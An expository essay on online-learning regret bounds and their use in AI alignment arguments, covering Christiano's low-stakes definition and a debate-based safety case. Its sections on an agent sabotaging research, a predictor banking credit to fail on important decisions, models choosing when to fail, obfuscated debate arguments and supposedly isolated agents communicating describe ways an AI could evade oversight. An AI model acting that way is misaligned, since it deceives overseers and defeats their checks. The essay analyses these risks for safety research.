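# Online-learning regret bounds as a template for worst-case alignment guarantees

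## What a regret bound promises and how one is proved

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies learners that make decisions one after another and get feedback after each. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how much worse such a learner does, in total, than the best single strategy from a list fixed in advance. The limit holds for every possible sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. Unlike most guarantees in statistics, it doesn't require the future to resemble the past, which is why it interested researchers in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend). One of them, Paul Christiano, used regret bounds as a model for what could be guaranteed about an AI system without assumptions about its future inputs. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built on his version in a sketch of a safety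 case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Such an argument depends on the theorem, which holds only under certain conditions.

### The game, round by round

The learner has N options and plays T rounds. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner gives every option a probability and draws one option at random with those probabilities.
2. The environment reveals the loss of every option for that round, a number between 0 and 1.
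3. The learner pays the loss of the option it drew and updates its probabilities.

The environment may know the learner's algorithm and current probabilities, but it must set the losses before it sees the draw. There are no other restrictions. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard textbook, treats the sequence as the product of an unspecified mechanism, which may be deterministic, random or hostile. An adversarial sequence is one that comes with no statistical assumptions and may have been chosen to hurt the learner.

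The regret bounds depend on the limit on the size of a loss. Hazan (2019) points out in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* that without this limit, an adversary could keep shrinking the scale of the losses so that the learner never made up for the first round. If losses run from 0 to some known M instead, one can divide them by M, and the bounds below grow by a factor of M.

No learner can guarantee a low total loss in this game, because the adversary can assign a loss of 1 to every option in every round. Instead, the learner is measured against a comparison class of strategies, often called "experts". Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed expert in that class on the same sequence. "Fixed" means following the same expert from the first round to the last, but the expert's advice can change, as when a weather model issues a different forecast every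 day.

### Why the learner must randomise

Suppose the learner picks between two options by a deterministic rule. An adversary who knows the rule can compute each pick in advance and assign a loss of 1 to it and 0 to the other option. After T rounds, the learner has lost T. The two options' losses also add up to T, so the better option has a loss of at most T/2. Regret is therefore at least T/2, and average regret per round stays at least 1/2 however long the game runs. With 16 options, the same strategy leaves the best option with a loss of at most T/16, so regret is at least 15T/16.

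Randomising weakens this attack because the adversary can know the odds but not the draw, and James Hannan showed in 1957 that it is enough to keep regret low. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes his setting as one where the player knows the game's payoff table and sees each of the opponent's moves. Always picking the option with the lowest total loss so far fails because that rule is deterministic, so Hannan added random noise to the totals before picking the lowest. For noise spread evenly between 0 and √(TN), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove an expected regret of at most 2√(TN), which is 800 for N = 16 options and T = 10,000 rounds. Since this bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, expected regret per round shrinks towards zero.

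A learner is Hannan consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, with probability 1, whatever the sequence. It can fall below zero because a learner that switches at lucky moments may beat every fixed option. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) attribute the late recognition of Hannan's result partly to his cryptic style, and report that computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered the result in the 1990s.

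### Exponential weights

The regret bound for exponential weights, or Hedge, grows much more slowly with the number of options. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) credits the algorithm to Freund and Schapire in 1997, as a generalisation of Littlestone and Warmuth's earlier weighted majority algorithm. Every option starts with weight 1. In each round the learner draws an option with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After seeing the losses, the learner multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η (eta) is a positive number. An option's weight therefore shrinks exponentially with its total loss.

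Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the bound by tracking the total weight W of all the options. W must fall fast if the learner does badly, but it cannot fall too far if even one option does well. The learner must therefore do nearly as well as the best option.

Let A be the learner's expected total loss over the T rounds and B the total loss of the best option. First comes the floor. An option with total loss B ends with weight e^(−ηB), and the total weight is at least the weight of that one option. Since W starts at N,

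ln(W at the end / W at the start) ≥ −ηB − ln N.

Next the ceiling. In a single round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e^(−η × loss), taken over the learner's own probabilities. An inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma covers averages of this kind: for a random quantity X between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of e^(−ηX) is at most −η times the average of X, plus η²/8. Here X is the loss of the option drawn, so its average is the learner's expected loss in that round. Adding up T rounds gives

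ln(W at the end / W at the start) ≤ −ηA + η²T/8.

The floor cannot lie above the ceiling. Putting the two together and dividing by η leaves

A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the expected regret. On the right, the first term is the cost of starting out ignorant of which option is best, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of overreacting to single rounds, and a higher rate increases it. The choice η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two equal, and their sum is

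√(T ln N / 2).

The proof used no fact about where the losses came from, only that they lie between 0 and 1.

Take N = 16. For T = 10,000 the learning rate is about 0.047, so a loss of 1 costs an option 4.6 per cent of its weight, and the bound on regret is about 118, or 0.012 a round. For T = 1,000,000 the bound is about 1,177, or 0.0012 a round. Extra options are cheap, because N enters only through its logarithm: a million of them in place of 16 would raise the 10,000-round figure from 118 to 263. (The computing cost is another matter, as the learner has to keep a million weights.)

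These figures are close to the best possible, since Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove that for large N and T no algorithm can improve on √(T ln N / 2) across all losses and sequences. They bound expected regret, and unlucky random draws can make the actual regret higher. A bound that holds for the actual regret with 99 per cent probability is larger by √((T/2) ln 100), which raises 118 to about 269. Setting the learning rate above also requires knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, the rate can instead fall as √(8 ln N / t) in round t, which makes the bound on expected regret about twice as large, 236 in the example. With that change, exponential weights is Hannan consistent.

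### Seeing only the loss of the option taken

So far the learner has seen the loss of every option in each round, which is called full feedback. This is often unrealistic. For example, a doctor who prescribes one drug does not find out how the patient would have done on another. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. Clinical trials led Thompson to study this problem in 1933. The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.

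The standard algorithm for this case, Exp3, estimates every option's loss from the one loss the learner observes. The learner divides that loss by the probability it had given to choosing that option, and uses zero as the estimate for all the others. If an option has probability one tenth and loss 0.5, its estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 0.5. The learner then runs exponential weights on the estimates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of √(2TN ln N) on its regret, measured against the option that is best in expectation.

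That exceeds the full-feedback bound by a factor of 2√N. For 16 options the factor is eight, and the bound is about 942 after 10,000 rounds (0.094 a round) and 9,419 after a million. The learner then needs 64 times as many rounds to bring average regret down to the full-feedback level. Adding options also raises the bound much more than it does with full feedback. With a million options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is larger than 10,000, the most the learner could lose, so it guarantees nothing. Better algorithms cannot lower the bound much, because Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that some sequences force a regret of at least √(TN)/20 on any learner.

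Under bandit feedback, the gap between expected and actual regret also widens, because dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates vary widely. A modified algorithm, Exp3.P, reduces this variance and has a regret bound that holds with any chosen probability. At 99 per cent, for 16 options, the bound is about 5,600 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.56 a round, which is close to useless. Over a million rounds it falls to 0.056 a round. A safety argument is about the one deployment that takes place, so it needs a bound that holds with high probability, and under bandit feedback such a bound is useful only after a great many rounds.

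### Gradient descent and convexity

Exponential weights keeps a number for every option, so it cannot handle a continuous range of options, such as the possible settings of a spam filter with thousands of adjustable parameters. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) gives an algorithm for such ranges. The learner picks a point x in some region, the environment reveals a loss function f over the whole region, and the learner steps from x in the direction in which f falls most steeply. If the step leads out of the region, the learner moves to the nearest point inside. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) states that this algorithm's total loss after T rounds exceeds that of the best single point in hindsight by an amount of order √T.

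The result requires convexity. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function f is convex if, for any points x and y and any α between 0 and 1,

f((1 − α)x + αy) ≤ (1 − α)f(x) + αf(y).

In words, the loss at a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of their losses. For a smooth function, this is equivalent to the graph never lying below any of its tangents: f(u) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(u − x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes at x.

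The proof uses convexity only once, at the start. Let u be the best fixed point. The tangent condition gives f(x) − f(u) ≤ ∇f(x)·(x − u), which bounds the regret of a round using the slope at the learner's point x. A step of size η changes the squared distance from x to u by at most −2η∇f(x)·(x − u) + η²G², where G is the steepest slope allowed, and moving back into the region never increases the distance. A round with high regret therefore brings the learner closer to u. The squared distance starts at no more than D², where D is the width of the region, and cannot go below zero, so it can fall by at most D² overall. Summing over the T rounds gives a regret of at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, which equals DG√T when η = D/(G√T).

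Without convexity, the first step fails because the slope at x gives no information about the loss at a distant point u. The learner can then settle in a local minimum even when a point farther away has much lower loss. A neural network's loss is generally not convex as a function of its parameters.

Exponential weights avoids the problem by randomising. The expected loss of a random draw is the average of the options' losses, weighted by their probabilities. It is therefore linear in the probabilities, and so convex, however irregular the options are. Gradient descent also works on these probabilities. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimisation for machine learning compare the two and find regret of order √(TN) for gradient descent and √(T ln N) for Hedge. With 16 options and 10,000 rounds, the gradient descent bound DG√T is about 566, while the Hedge bound is 118. The choice is thus between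 a finite list of options with arbitrary losses and a continuous range with convex losses.

### What the theorem leaves open

Regret is measured relative to the best strategy in the comparison class, so the guarantee is only as good as that strategy. If the best of 16 strategies errs in 3,000 rounds out of 10,000, a learner that errs 3,118 times has kept within the bound. The guarantee is much stronger when the class has an excellent member. Suppose 16 experts predict yes or no and one of them is never wrong. A learner that follows the majority of the experts who have not yet erred makes at most four mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining. For cases between these two, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a regret bound of √(2B ln N) + ln N, where N is the number of experts and B is the best expert's total loss, which the learner must know in advance. If B is 100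 and N is 16, regret is at most about 26. Showing that the class contains a good strategy requires separate evidence.

A class of fixed strategies may also be too weak a standard if the right strategy changes over time. One can enlarge the class to include every plan that switches between the 16 options at most nine times in 10,000 rounds. The number of such plans is enormous, but it enters the bound only through its logarithm, so the bound on expected regret rises from 118 to about 697.

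The bound also limits only the total excess loss, not when it occurs. Over a million rounds, the 1,177 units of excess loss could all come in one unbroken run, or in the rounds where an error does most damage. A stretch of poor choices can even last much longer than 1,177 rounds if the learner did well earlier. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi construct a case with three options, X, Y and Z, in which Z is terrible for the first two thirds of the game and the best of the three for the last third. By then Z has almost no weight left, so exponential weights plays mostly Y to the end, although Z is better in each of those rounds. Regret stays low throughout because Y is the best fixed option over the whole game.

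Finally, the proof needs an update in every round. If feedback stops, the weights freeze, and at least one of the 16 options has a probability of at most 1/16. An adversary can then assign a loss of 0 to that option and 1 to all the others in every later round. The learner falls behind that option by at least 15/16 per round, so in the long run regret grows in proportion to time. A learner that has stopped learning can still perform well, but only if later rounds resemble earlier ones, which is the assumption regret bounds were meant to avoid.

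## Turning the bound into a claim about alignment

Christiano made the case for regret bounds in a 2015 post, *Online guarantees and AI control*. He wanted to work out in advance what people could safely build from an AI system that predicts well, which required a definition of predicting well. He compared two guarantees.

Under a batch guarantee, a predictor trained on many examples does almost as well, in expectation, on a new example from the same distribution as the best fixed predictor in the comparison class. Christiano thought this nearly impossible to use rigorously, because the data a system receives after training normally differ from its training data. An online guarantee is a regret bound, so it holds on any sequence. He considered it almost as easy to achieve and much more useful, but admitted that it is crude and poorly describes how even algorithms designed to satisfy it perform.

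An online guarantee still depends on feedback, and some plans rely on a system where no feedback is available. For example, developers might train a system on questions they can answer and then use it for questions they can't. Many different models fit the known answers, and no online guarantee determines which of them the system has learned.

### The predictor that saves up credit

Christiano argued that a regret bound against a human benchmark would not be enough, because a predictor can offset errors on important predictions by outperforming the human on trivia. Suppose a predictor makes 10,000 predictions about some trivial detail that looks random to people, and 1,000 predictions that guide important decisions. A human gets half of the trivia wrong and all of the important predictions right, for a total of 5,000 errors. The predictor gets all of the trivia right and every important prediction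 wrong, for a total of 1,000 errors. Its regret against the human is minus 4,000, so it is an excellent predictor by the standard of the guarantee.

Christiano found such behaviour very unnatural and looked for a guarantee that would exclude it. A human who could consult the predictor would trust it on the trivia, ignore it on the important questions, and make no errors. The predictor's regret against this human-predictor team is 1,000. He therefore proposed a comparison class containing every "simple modification" of the predictor, such as all the strategies that people could carry out with its help. The exponential-weights bound for 16 experts and 11,000 rounds is about 123, so a predictor with a regret bound of that size against such a class could not behave this way.

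He called this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". The experts' advice now depends on the learner's output, so the ordinary theorem does not apply directly, although Christiano later wrote that similar methods give bounds of this type. Because the bound counts every error equally, however serious, a regret of 123 would also still allow 123 errors, all of which could fall among the 1,000 predictions that matter.

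### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Christiano stated a version that measures errors by how much harm they do. He restricted it to a setting he called low-stakes, in which any small set of decisions matters little. He considered only the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The low-stakes setting requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. It excludes catastrophes, which he had treated separately in 2016.

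A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people could not understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still gradually go badly wrong.

The formal definition concerns a system that receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces outputs y[1] to y[T]. It uses three quantities.

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.
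- ρ (rho), the stake per decision, is the largest possible difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two outputs y and y′.
- k, the latency, is the number of decisions before retraining catches up. Developers can train the system on all data up to step t before it makes the decision at step t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve. This means the gap is at most a constant times ρk√T, where the constant doesn't depend on ρ, k or T.

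These are conditions on the world and the speed of retraining, and none requires the AI system to be trying to do the right thing. When a commenter pointed this out, Christiano agreed that it might be the core of the definition's appeal, since a designer can't make the problem easier by assuming good behaviour. He added that the separation is imperfect because U depends partly on the training procedure.

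### From total regret to single decisions

A decision can change the situation the system faces in all its later decisions. To apply a regret bound, Christiano therefore had to show that the total shortfall is a sum of gaps, one for each decision.

Let y\*[t] be the output that an aligned model would give at step t. Aligned behaviour from the start has expected utility U[1](y\*[1]), and the system actually achieves U[T](y[T]). Regret is the first minus the second:

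regret = U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]).

By definition, U[t](y[t]) assumes aligned behaviour from step t + 1 onwards. Giving the aligned output at step t + 1 is therefore what it already counted on, so on average

U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]).

The regret is the sum of the gaps U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) from step 1 to step T. The amount subtracted at each step equals the amount added at the next, so everything in the sum cancels except the first term and the last.

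Suppose three aligned decisions would be worth £100. The system's first decision costs £3, so even aligned behaviour from then on would bring only £97. Its second decision is as good as the aligned one. Its third costs £5, which leaves £92. The regret is £100 − £92 = £8, which is the sum of the gaps of £3, £0 and £5.

The gaps can now serve as the losses in the online game. Christiano proposed training the system on them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from samples and is the form of gradient descent that developers use for neural networks. If the losses were convex and the aligned model stayed the same throughout, SGD would meet the target of O(ρk√T).

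Christiano's benchmark at each step is the aligned model that is competitive with the current system, so the benchmark improves as the system does. This keeps the 2015 idea, since a system can't build up credit by outperforming a weaker benchmark. But the standard theorem compares the learner with one fixed strategy. Christiano thought that bounds against modified versions of the learner would cover a changing benchmark. He thought another option was to use the most capable aligned model at the end of training as a fixed benchmark, which he expected to be harder.

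No one can compute U[t] exactly either, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore aimed only to do as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, rather than on every possible sequence. This loses part of the appeal of regret bounds, because the guarantee now depends on somebody's judgement of each decision. The UK AI Security Institute's safety case relies on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, to provide that judgement.

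### The bound in pounds

Set the constant to 1, and suppose that no decision can make a difference of more than £100, that the system makes 50 decisions before retraining catches up, and that it makes a million decisions in all. The bound is then

£100 × 50 × √1,000,000 = £5 million,

or £5 a decision. The worst possible total is £100 million, so the system can lose at most a twentieth of it. Over 100 million decisions the bound would be £50 million, which is only 50p a decision.

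With a stake of £1 million per decision, the same formula gives £50 billion. In both cases the bound allows the equivalent of 50,000 worst-possible decisions. A large business might absorb 50,000 losses of £100, but a guarantee that allows 50,000 losses of £1 million has no practical use.

Slow retraining also makes the bound useless. If the latency rises from 50 decisions to 1,000, the bound in the £100 example rises to £100 million, which is the most the system could lose.

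The factor k is larger than necessary, at least for convex losses. Developers could run 50 learners in rotation, each making every fiftieth decision, so that each gets feedback on its last decision before making its next. Each learner would make 20,000 decisions, with regret of at most £100 × √20,000, or about £14,000. Their combined regret would be at most about £707,000, rather than £5 million. If developers score only a random tenth of the decisions, a bound that grows with √T becomes about 3.2 times as large, provided the system can't predict which decisions they will score.

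### Regret that falls due after deployment

In a 2018 online discussion of Christiano's research agenda, a critic asked what would happen if regret at the end of training was 1,000 below the provable limit. The model could then answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly and still satisfy the bound. The critic had hoped developers could make the model use up these remaining errors during training. Christiano replied that they could not, because they would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

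He relied on average performance instead. If a model in the comparison class does well on average over a sequence of questions, the learner does nearly as well. Getting at least one right answer might mean asking 1,001 times, which he expected to be a tiny share of the training run. Getting a majority of right answers would take 2,001. His intended task was roughly to find an input on which another AI model misbehaves. Developers can repeat this task, and one success is enough to expose the model.

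The trivia problem came up again in this discussion, because a checking system could do well on every model except the one developers were about to use, with little effect on its average. Christiano's safeguard was to devote about half of the system's tasks to the current model, so that it couldn't fail there and keep a good average.

The critic also pointed out that developers must collect new human feedback to deal with late regret, and that people may be very slow compared with AI systems. Christiano accepted this but said the same is true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned competitor could get its new training data directly from the world. In the later formula, this problem raises k, because more decisions pass before each correction if the system makes decisions faster and people don't speed up.

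Christiano's reply therefore works for questions developers can ask repeatedly while training continues, but it offers no protection for a decision the system makes only once. For the £100 system, 1,000 wrong answers in a row cost at most £100,000, but with £1 million at stake on each answer, they could cost £1 billion.

### Utility that is not a sum

Another objection in the 2018 discussion was that the value of a system's behaviour is not a sum over its decisions. One wrong character can crash a program, and a second then does no further harm. Two copies of a system may have to pick the same meeting place, so neither copy's choice is good or bad by itself.

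Christiano answered that each decision should be scored by its marginal impact, the difference it makes given everything else. He conceded that a learner scored this way may never improve. If a prize requires three correct steps and the learner currently gets all three wrong, correcting one step gains nothing. He left this problem to the overseer, who could penalise the first mistake according to what a fully trained system would go on to achieve.

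The 2021 definition of U[t] does the same, because it assumes aligned behaviour at every later step. If the prize is £300, a mistake at the first of three steps costs the full £300, and later mistakes cost nothing more. The gaps still add up to the right total, but the stake per decision is £300 rather than the £100 from an equal split. If one wrong character can crash a program, ρ is the value of the whole program.

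Dividing a task among many small votes doesn't avoid this. As another participant noted, voting protects against independent errors, but a flawed AI system is more likely to make the same error many times. If 101 votes decide a question and 50 are already wrong, one more wrong vote loses the value of the whole task, so ρ equals that value. The derivation still holds despite this objection, but fewer settings have low stakes than the size of each decision would suggest.

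Christiano also argued that every decision-maker faces these difficulties, so they count against his approach only if an unaligned rival handles them better. This is a fair reply when comparing research programmes, but it helps less in a safety case, which has to show that a particular system is safe enough, whatever its rivals can do.

### Whether neural networks obey an online bound

Christiano acknowledged that the proof for SGD does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex, and he proposed a weaker benchmark, the "best learnable model". He argued that if SGD fails to find the best possible network, the failure hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. Any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is roughly what a regret bound against the aligned model requires. He described the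 argument as heuristic.

A commenter objected that the relevant alternative may be something else, such as the people who would otherwise do the work. If they outperform every network that SGD can find, low regret against the best learnable network gives little assurance. The benchmark also needs a definition that does not depend on the outcome. If "learnable" means "whatever SGD finds", regret is small by definition, so the claim is empty.

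Christiano's argument can be tested, because it requires a network to remain able to learn as its data change. He wrote in 2021 that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted this picture, and that he would revise his view if evidence went against it. Later research on loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things rather than forgetting old ones, is evidence against it. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024, in experiments based on images of handwritten digits, that plasticity loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and appears earlier in smaller networks.

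Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

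At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after more cycles, but eventually every model got worse at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The effect was small. Doubling a model's size delayed the onset by a factor of only about 1.8. Extrapolating to a model with a billion parameters, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict the first signs of decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. That roughly agrees with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, which found that models of this size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training.

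Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity without abrupt changes of language, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, though the loss came later in the 27-million-parameter model. None of the internal signs of trouble that the researchers tracked, such as nearly inactive units, reliably matched the decline, so developers have no single internal indicator to watch.

Neural networks lose substantially less plasticity when tasks change gradually. Liu and Mou (2026) show this in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* by taking standard tests with abrupt task changes and blending each task into the next. They also prove a result that partly replaces convexity. If the loss function is bowl-shaped near the current solution and each change is small enough, gradient descent stays inside the bowl and follows its lowest point as the bowl moves.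 That point may not be the best solution overall, however. The theorem also brings back an assumption about future inputs, because it requires gradual change and an adversarial sequence can change abruptly.

These experiments don't measure regret. A network that learns Vietnamese more slowly might still have low regret on the data it receives, and the largest model in the multilingual tests is tiny by 2026 standards. But an online bound requires average regret to keep shrinking however long the system runs, and a network that adapts more and more slowly may stop meeting that requirement. Christiano's claim that the experiments fit the theory is therefore no longer reliable for networks that train continuously for a very long time.

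Developers can avoid accumulated plasticity loss by retraining a fresh network on all the data so far. The low-stakes definition permits this, but retraining takes longer, which raises k. If the latency in the £100 example went from 50 decisions to 500, the bound would go from £5 million to £50 million. Retraining is also close to the rule that Hannan had to randomise, which chooses whatever fits all past data best, and nobody has proved that the randomness in neural network training is a good enough substitute for his noise.

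## Using the bound in a safety case based on debate

Christiano's target requires a correct score for every decision, which is hard to get once an AI system is better at its work than the people checking it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) try to supply these scores by training AI systems to debate each other, with a human or a model of a human picking the winner. They call the safety case a sketch because some of the evidence it needs does not exist yet, and they concede that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

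### The agent in the offline datacentre

The system in the sketch is a somewhat superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a technical question, and the agent uses the machines as it likes for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. It returns something like a research paper that would have taken a person one to two weeks, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system, which advises researchers but can't run code, needs a separate argument.

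Buhl and colleagues rest the safety case on four claims.

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could do much better by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, at most a share ε′ of the system's outputs are wrong.
3. During deployment, retraining keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

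In deployment, two debaters argue over every action the agent takes, for example whether it was the right next step. After every k actions, developers retrain the agent on the results, with the same reward as before. Claim 3 depends almost entirely on this retraining. Without it, an agent that behaved well only because it was in training could behave differently once deployed. Claim 4 also depends on the retraining, because a saboteur would have to use actions that debate does not catch.

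### One wrong answer in 8,000

A low error rate per answer is not enough when each answer depends on many others. *Handling adversarial errors* (Christiano, 2015) gives the example of an AI system that is asked whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The overseer asks the system the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if all three answers are consistent. It then picks one half at random and repeats the check. After about 13 halvings it reaches a single number, which a person can check by hand. If the system makes no errors at any level, its original answer must be right.

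Now suppose the system's only mistake is to classify 1 as prime. It is right about the other 7,999 numbers, but its count is off by one, so its final answer is always wrong. A random path ends at 1 once in 8,000 tries, so the system gives an average of 8,000 wrong answers before it gets the feedback it needs.

Christiano concluded that something has to direct the checks towards the answers most likely to be wrong. In the original form of recursive debate, one system breaks its answer into subclaims, and an opponent directs the checks by choosing which subclaims to challenge. An opponent that knows 1 isn't prime can challenge the subclaims that lead to that error and expose it in 13 steps.

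This fails if the opponent knows that there is a flaw but not where. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be too hard for either of them, in which case the opponent can't tell which subclaim to attack. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the tactic first appeared in experiments with human debaters, who won with complicated false arguments in which neither side could locate the flaw.

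### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to do the search. A prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round debates that subclaim, and the prover earns a reward if the round shows an error in the direction it named. Human judgement decides the last round.

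Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 0.1, so the prover gains little by hiding the flaw.

The proof that a good enough estimator exists also uses a regret bound, the one for gradient descent. It starts with an estimator that treats all answers as equally likely. Whenever the prover can tell the estimates from the truth with an average advantage of at least δ, the estimates move one gradient step to reduce that advantage. The regret bound limits the average advantage over all steps, so the process must end. For a single yes-or-no answer and δ = 0.1, it ends within 1,800 steps. Nobody can run this procedure, because each step requires the true answers, but it limits how large the estimator has to be.

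An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. Let s be a number such that, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × p. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this number ρ, but it is unrelated to the stake per decision.) If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, then s is 4 for the claim that most of them did, regardless of how many studies there are.

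In the primes example, s is 2 at every halving, because an error in either half reverses the result. The guaranteed advantage of honesty shrinks by a factor of s at each level, so after 13 levels it is on the order of 1/8,000. Developers would then need thousands of debates to get a useful training signal, which is no better than Christiano's random check. Prover-estimator debate is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than to ones that a single error can overturn. The estimator can defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

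Buhl and colleagues relied on this protocol before its publication. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. It replaces the conditional probabilities in the definition of stability (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others) with the probability of each subclaim taken by itself.

The corrected theorem sets demanding conditions. With s = 4 and three levels of subclaims, guaranteeing an error rate below 1 per cent requires the prover to be able to answer every subclaim on all but one question in 128,000, and its arguments must be stable equally often. Training must also come so close to equilibrium that neither debater could gain more than 1/128,000 by changing its strategy. The size of the estimator in the proof scales with the square of 128,000, which is about 16 billion.

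Practice also lags behind theory. Irving said in the June interview that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that nobody could yet prove, even in a simple mathematical model, that AI systems can reliably supervise themselves as they grow stronger. He added that debates between current models broke down after a few turns.

### The error that retraining cannot remove

Even after successful training, a share ε′ of outputs are wrong but still win their debates. The judge's random slips average out over training, but systematic ones do not, and more retraining only rewards the same errors again. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they give a possible bound on total regret:

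O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

Here ρ is the stake per decision, k the latency and T the number of decisions. The retraining term, ρk√T, is Christiano's bound for a system with a perfect training objective. The residual-error term, ρε′T, is the total loss if every decision that debate gets wrong loses the full stake.

Suppose the stake is £100, the latency is 10 decisions, ε′ is 0.01 and the constant is 1.

| Decisions | Retraining term | Residual-error term | Total per decision |
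|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £100,000 | £10,000 | £11.00 |
| 1,000,000 | £1 million | £1 million | £2.00 |
| 100,000,000 | £10 million | £100 million | £1.10 |

The two terms are equal at a million decisions, and at 100 million the residual-error term is ten times the other. The bound on average harm never falls below ρε′, which is £1 here, so it no longer implies Hannan consistency.

In general, the terms are equal at (k/ε′)² decisions. Before that point, faster retraining lowers the bound considerably. Long after it, the only ways for developers to gain much are to make debate more accurate or to reduce the stakes.

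### Twenty bad actions

For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. They argue that the agent can't take that many in one run, which they consider straightforward to show from the error rate and the number of actions. But the result depends heavily on how errors cluster.

Suppose a run has 500 actions, the error rate is 1 per cent, and Z, the number of bad actions that causes unacceptable harm, is 20. The average run then contains five bad actions. If errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million contains 20 or more. But the average would also be five if the agent behaved perfectly in three runs out of four and took 20 bad actions in the fourth. A quarter of all runs would then end in unacceptable harm. Without assuming independence, guaranteeing a one-in-a-million risk requires an error rate of at most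 one in 25 million.

Independence is hard to justify here. UK AISI's 2025 research agenda points out that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, while the worst case for safety is a model that chooses when to fail. Buhl and colleagues also assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and the 25 per cent figure is the one consistent with that assumption.

The regret bound can't close this gap, because a single run is too short. Over 500 decisions with a latency of 10, the retraining term alone allows the equivalent of 224 worst possible mistakes. Retraining after every action would still allow 22, which is more than Z. Claim 4 therefore needs other evidence of a limit on errors within each run.

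One source could be the final check, in which a separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper several times and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate misses 1 per cent of flawed papers, independently of the others, all three of three debates will miss only one flawed paper in a million. But if a flaw exploits a blind spot in the judge, three debates may be no more likely to catch it than one.

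The calculation also requires that runs can't coordinate, since four average runs together contain 20 bad actions. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent coordination, but METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. A safety case therefore needs evidence that runs are isolated. In the discussion below UK AISI's forum version of the sketch, a co-author called claim 4 the weakest part and said they hadn't put enough emphasis on the risk that the set-up would not hold.

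### Equilibrium on average

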